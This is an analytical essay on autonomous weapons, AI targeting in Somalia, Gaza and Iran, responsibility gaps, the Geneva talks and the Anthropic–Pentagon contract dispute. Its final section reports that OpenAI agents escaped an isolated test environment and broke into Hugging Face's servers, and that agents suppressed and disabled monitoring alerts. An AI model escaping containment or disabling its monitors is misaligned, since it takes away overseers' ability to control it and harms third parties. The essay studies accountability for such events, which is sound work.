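The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots do not get tired, angry or afraid, and that an army can let one wait for the enemy to fire first, since losing it costs only money. He cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. Arkin expected machines to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly.

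Heller, a professor of international law, argues that the law on discrimination mostly depends on what an attacker can see, though critics often claim that it requires insight into other people's intentions. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever he privately intends, and recognising a uniform is a similar task. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs towards her children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. Heller grants that a calm person would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns looked real, but he asks readers to imagine instead a recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die.

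People do make such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error under pressure.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Heller's evidence for machine vision includes a Chinese company's figure of 94.78 percent for sorting photographs of consumer goods, and a figure of nearly 95 percent from a promotional video for a weapons detector meant for places like shopping malls. The invented system above scored about the same, and most of the people on its list were civilians. The legal scholar Marta Bo adds that a test on one sample of data may not predict performance in another setting, and that nobody has comparable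 statistics on human targeting errors. She also rejects comparing humans with machines, because armies mostly use the two together and each influences the other's errors.

A strike in Syria in October 2019 supports her last point. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died and a third lost an arm, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

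Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting if it can show that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard at sea and in the air. For close fighting in dense cities, he now allows that this may take decades or never happen, a more cautious view than in his 2023 article. He challenges his critics to explain why anyone should reject a weapon that kills fewer civilians. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) offers one answer, arguing that even weapons that obey the law could conflict with its humanitarian spirit. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, such as one who is bathing. Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane overall, given the hatred and bias that accompany it.

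Heller's comparative standard is the right one, but no army has published the evidence needed to meet it. The closest test comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, compared the two years before with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths, but they also don't support the claim that it prevented any.

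The Somali figures also show that the comparison has to include the number of strikes as well as the safety of each one. If a system halved the share of strikes that hit civilians but led an army to strike four times as often, the number of strikes that hit civilians would double.

### The target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. Lavender allegedly marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. *Autonomous Decision-Making in Armed Conflict* (Sowemimo, 2026) lists some of the signs it reportedly used to identify them, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing one's phone or address. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb, and a third, Where's Daddy, alerted operators when a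 marked man came home.

One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That corresponds to the second row of the table. According to the officers, the army also allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, the army had replaced the judgement that proportionality requires with a fixed limit.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently and that officers assess proportionality for each strike.

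In the magazine's account, the officers said that a manual check of several hundred names had found about 90 percent linked to Hamas, a figure more favourable to the system than the invented example. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. But not everyone linked to Hamas is a combatant, and the officers said the system sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants. Changing address is also a poor sign of militancy in a war that drove most of Gaza's people from their homes.

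Outsiders don't know how many of the marked people the army attacked, how many civilians died in those attacks, or whether the 90 percent figure still applied as the list grew. The systems are classified, and Sowemimo concedes that many technical details cannot be verified. The testimony and the denial conflict on what the software was for and how carefully people checked it, and only the army's records could resolve this.

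### The school in Minab

Far more is public about the use of AI in the American and Israeli war on Iran, though the most important document is still secret. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

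Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the American reporting, relays their account. Years earlier, the US military had listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for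 identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both may be true, but neither shows how much the recommendation influenced the people who approved the strike. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility.

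In his 2023 article, Heller expects autonomous weapons to have an advantage in proportionality because more accurate weapons do less damage around their targets. But precision reduces harm only if the target is the right one. Minab illustrates the difference between hitting a target accurately and choosing the right target, which Heller's article tends to conflate.

### Time, doubt and a second look

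The rule of discrimination has not broken, because a regulator with access to every record and no political pressure could still apply it to all these cases and get definite answers. The regulator would order the Israeli army to show what evidence it had against each person besides the software's mark, and would ask the Pentagon why a building that looked like a school in 2018 was still on a target list in 2026. Doubt about a person or a building should have led to more checking or to no attack.

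When analysts built each target by hand, the work took time, and colleagues could raise doubts along the way. This delay helped people apply the rules, though the rules never required a set amount of it. The delay has now shrunk. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of Maven in which an operator can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

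Speed is only part of the explanation. Planners can prepare the targets for the first day of a war months in advance, so 1,000 strikes in 24 hours need not mean hasty decisions. In Minab's case, the military had had more than six years to notice the school, but it had no reliable way to pass an analyst's doubts to the people choosing targets. It had also cut the staff whose job was to look for such problems. A Pentagon programme begun in 2022 called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Ending it was a political choice that better software would not have reversed.

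Article 57 requires only "feasible" precautions, which leaves a gap that an army can exploit by generating targets quickly. An army that generates 1,000 targets a day and has 50 reviewers can argue that a long review of each is not feasible, even though it chose the number of targets. If a proper review takes two hours and each reviewer works ten hours a day, they can check 250 targets a day. Limiting strikes to that capacity would stop the army from using its own pace to justify shorter reviews. The limit would need exceptions for incoming missiles and for attacks on troops already under fire, and commanders would lose some lawful targets that moved while awaiting review.

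Neither discrimination nor proportionality limits the total number of civilians killed in a war. Each rule judges one attack at a time, so an army could comply in every case and still kill far more civilians than it would have with fewer targets. Just war theory leaves that total to the separate judgement about whether the war is worth fighting, which governments make before they know how many targets the software will find. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause after grave harm to civilians, commission an independent audit and publish the results. Such a pause would be a response to accumulated harm while the war was still going on.

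Software could also help flag doubtful targets. A program that compared each entry in a target database with recent satellite images might have detected the football pitch in Minab. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

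## Responsibility for what a machine does

Nine months after missiles hit the school in Minab, nobody has publicly answered for the deaths. Anyone who wants to punish such a mistake or compensate its victims has to know who was responsible.

In all four frameworks, a responsible person is broadly someone who knew or should have known what they were doing, could have acted differently, and must answer to somebody who can demand reasons and impose consequences. The first two conditions go back at least to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. Leo XIII addressed employers who set their workers' hours themselves. The Nuremberg Code holds experimenters personally responsible, and just war theory does the same for the commander who gave the order. Data protection differs slightly, because it places duties on whichever organisation decides why and how to use the data.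 In 2023 the EU's highest court held that regulators may fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach without first identifying the employee behind it.

Sometimes many people each contribute a little to a disaster, and each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Minab looks like an example of it. An investigator with every record could work out who should have passed on the analyst's doubts. A responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm, is worse because no human can fairly be held responsible, however much the investigator knows.

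### The case for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He was writing about machines that learn, not about weapons in particular, and his argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes the rules by which it works. If the machine departs from them, the maker is at fault, and if someone ignores the instructions, the operator is.
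3. A learning machine changes its rules in response to what it encounters in use.
4. When it does harm, neither the maker nor the operator may have been able to predict or prevent what it did.
5. Nobody then meets the conditions in the first step, so society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which it can blame no one.

Most of today's language models stop changing after release, so the third step does not quite describe them. But their rules came from training rather than from an engineer, so the fourth step can hold even without learning during use.

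The argument's weak point is its fourth step, which does not separate prediction from prevention. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict which child it will bite, but can keep it on a lead.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He held that soldiers may kill justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths, and that armies owe this even to their enemies. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but attacks for reasons of its own, so Sparrow asked who could be blamed.

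- **The programmer.** If the makers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A machine that makes its own choices will also make some that its programmers never foresaw, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
- **The commander.** Officers already answer for artillery that sometimes misses. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine whom it kills, and at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair.
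- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be blamed themselves. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

His conclusion applies only to a machine with that much independence. He accepted that the commander can be responsible for what simpler weapons do, and nearly everything armies use now is a simpler weapon in this sense.

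### Command responsibility

The law has long held officers responsible for people they do not fully control. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that this doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes a human hierarchy, but then recommends it as a key remedy.

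The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Read literally, the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. But the doctrine's standard of knowledge can be applied without a subordinate. A commander who deploys a weapon despite having reason to know that it mistakes tractors for rocket launchers has personally done wrong.

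Criminal courts may still be unable to convict that commander, because the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and carelessness is rarely a war crime. This limit is older than AI. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Some of what people call AI's accountability gap is this leniency towards fatal mistakes in war.

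### Tolerable error and the sleeping captain

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed in 2016 that governments should treat an autonomous weapon as engineers treat a bridge. A public authority would set a level of reliability, and the weapon must not expose civilians to more risk than human soldiers would. If the weapon met the standard and still killed the wrong person, the death would be an accident for which nobody was to blame. If it fell short, whoever built, approved or used it would be at fault.

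Suppose human crews attack the wrong target once in 100 attacks, and a government permits a weapon only if it makes that mistake at most once in 200. To be 95 percent confident of that, inspectors would need about 600 test attacks without a mistake, in conditions close to real fighting. A weapon that just met the standard would then make about 50 mistakes in 10,000 attacks, and on this view nobody would be to blame for them. But if it made 15 in its first 1,000, when a weapon that just met the standard would make about 5, a commander who kept using it could no longer plead ignorance.

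This reply challenges the basis of Matthias's argument. Nobody can know which attack will go wrong, but people can know roughly how many will, and that is enough to decide whether to use the weapon. The difficulty is political, because the people who bear the risk live in the country under attack and have no say over the authority that sets the standard.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US Defense Department study centre, Filler argues that any gap in responsibility results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. Filler compares a commander who uses AI to a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for making sure her crew could work safely without her. The commander likewise exercises control in advance,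 by choosing the kinds of target, setting limits and understanding where the system fails.

Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can record how a system reached a recommendation, possibly in more detail than any officer could recall, but somebody with authority still has to read it and act on it.

The chapter's most useful claim for answering Sparrow is that nobody may use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand its behaviour. A commander who could foresee roughly what the aircraft would do is responsible for the result, and one who could not is responsible for sending it. The remaining case is a weapon that passed honest tests and then failed in a way nobody could have anticipated, which can happen with any machine.

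The captain is a less convincing comparison. She accepted command on known terms, and she can train her crew and remove a bad officer. An officer who receives a targeting system from headquarters may not be able to inspect its training or refuse to use it. Holding that officer responsible as a captain would close the gap by making the officer a scapegoat. Filler warns that blame can fall on operators who have no practical ability to intervene while their leaders plead ignorance. The institutional choice therefore belongs mostly to those who buy and approve the systems. An army could require a named senior official to sign for each system and each type of use before any unit receives the system.

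### Meaningful human control

Most proposals for repair use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it its best-known philosophical analysis in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the crew of a tank surrenders, the reason for attacking has gone and the system holds its fire.
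- **Tracing.** The outcome traces back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack. Leo XIV asks for more in paragraph 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the summary on the American bishops' site, USCCB, there must be a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human person, nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes, and the world's nations must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians. The chain of responsibility resembles tracing, but the ban on delegation has no counterpart in the philosophers' account. Three cases show where the two accounts differ.

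| Case | Tracking | Tracing | Leo XIV's ban on delegating lethal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles | Met | Met, by the captain who switches it on | Probably met, since it destroys missiles and not people |
| A list of suspects that officers approve in 20 seconds each | Not met | Not met, as the officers cannot judge the list | Met only on paper |
| A drone that attacks any tank it finds in an empty area for two hours | Met, while the area stays empty | Met, by a commander who knows its limits | Not met |

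The second case is close to what Israeli officers described in Gaza. A human made every decision, but the people who approved the names knew too little to be in control. In his summary, Leo XIV asks for "self-aware, responsible" control. Such approvals would hardly meet that standard, but an army could claim to comply by pointing to the officer who gave them. The two philosophical conditions are a more reliable test for this problem.

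In the third case, the philosophers' test permits the drone and the pope's forbids it. His rule has practical advantages, since an inspector can check more easily whether a person decided on each attack than whether a system responds to moral reasons, and a person at the controls can still refuse. But it would rule out the drone even if the alternative were artillery that would kill more bystanders. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise system to keep a clear conscience accepts avoidable deaths, though this argument depends on the system actually being more precise.

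### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and ban blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting a text, which as of 2025 called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The draft listed ways to achieve this, including limits on the types of target and on how long, over what area and at what scale a weapon may operate.

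Those measures are the kind of advance control Filler describes, and a strict inspector could enforce a two-hour limit. The adjective is harder to enforce, because it leaves each army to judge how much control its own context requires.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide whether to turn the draft into law. According to Jurist, a legal news service, a bloc of seven states that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico sought a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons.

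The conference therefore gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The chosen verb lets states finish a text and then call it guidance. Russia reasonably argues that the existing rules on whom soldiers may attack still decide most cases. But those rules do not require anyone to be answerable for a particular weapon, and that is the gap in responsibility.

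Willing states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They did this for anti-personnel mines, agreeing the Ottawa treaty in 1997 after the convention had failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European members gave notice in 2025 that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that were not going to build them first.

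### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, limits on military AI can come from contracts. Anthropic tried this with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department began using a special version of Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department raised no security concern about those terms, granted the company a top secret facility clearance, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

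In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide services under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

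On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

The government has a serious point that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. Hegseth objected to a private firm holding a "veto" over military operations, and a senior official's account of a December meeting supports him. According to the official, Anthropic suggested that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. That would have put a private executive into the chain of command. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions.

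The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. The limits were also purely contractual. Once the department has Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the department uses it, change it or switch it off.

Tracing requires knowledge that was split between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic knew more about how Claude fails, and only the department knew what it would use Claude for. Testing by the department could combine the two kinds of knowledge, and its staff and cloud suppliers do evaluate each model before use. Amodei's emails also matter, whatever becomes of the contract, because in them he told the department that Anthropic considered Claude unsafe for autonomous killing. Sparrow thought that such a warning moves responsibility from the makers to the army, and an officer who ignored it would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have known of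 the danger.

A contract term that allows "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law. A Pentagon directive, as updated in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each attack. A department that opposes binding rules in Geneva and accepts only legal limits in its contracts has little to restrict its discretion beyond the general law of war.

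The courts have not decided who was right about autonomous weapons. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the law on supply chain risks, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. She stressed that the department remains free to choose another supplier. In a separate case, followed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a designation under a different statute on 25 September, finding that the defence secretary had not exceeded his authority. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings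 in three major cases since 2018.

As of early December, Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other. Neither ruling requires the government to accept a supplier's limits. If a company refuses to sell, a rival can take the contract the same evening, so limits that bind every supplier would need to come from Congress or a treaty.

### OpenAI in a California court

Responsibility for AI agents is also reaching civil courts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing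 advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

The facts resemble the cases Matthias described. Nobody at OpenAI is alleged to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and presumably nobody could have predicted the route they took. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta nevertheless calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The case therefore depends on how precisely a company has to foresee a harm to be responsible for it.

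Courts have usually asked whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not each event. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies did not need to know which child would be poisoned. If a court applies the same approach to OpenAI, it will ask whether the company knew that agents with hacking skills might leave a weak test environment, even if no one expected them to reach Hugging Face.

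Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a November paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after July, so they cannot by themselves prove what OpenAI knew when it ran the test. They are more relevant to his request for changes, which concerns what the company does next.

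OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed steps OpenAI has taken since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. His first argument could hurt OpenAI, because if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. The argument would help the company only if no lab knew how to prevent such escapes. Even then, OpenAI could have postponed the test or run it on machines without an internet connection.

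Another branch of law does not depend on fault. American courts generally make companies that blast with explosives pay for the damage they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Applying that rule to dangerous tests of AI agents would entitle an organisation in Hugging Face's position to compensation and give labs a reason to isolate their tests properly. It would not establish that anyone had done wrong. Sparrow thought the dead were owed such a finding, but no one died in the Hugging Face incident.
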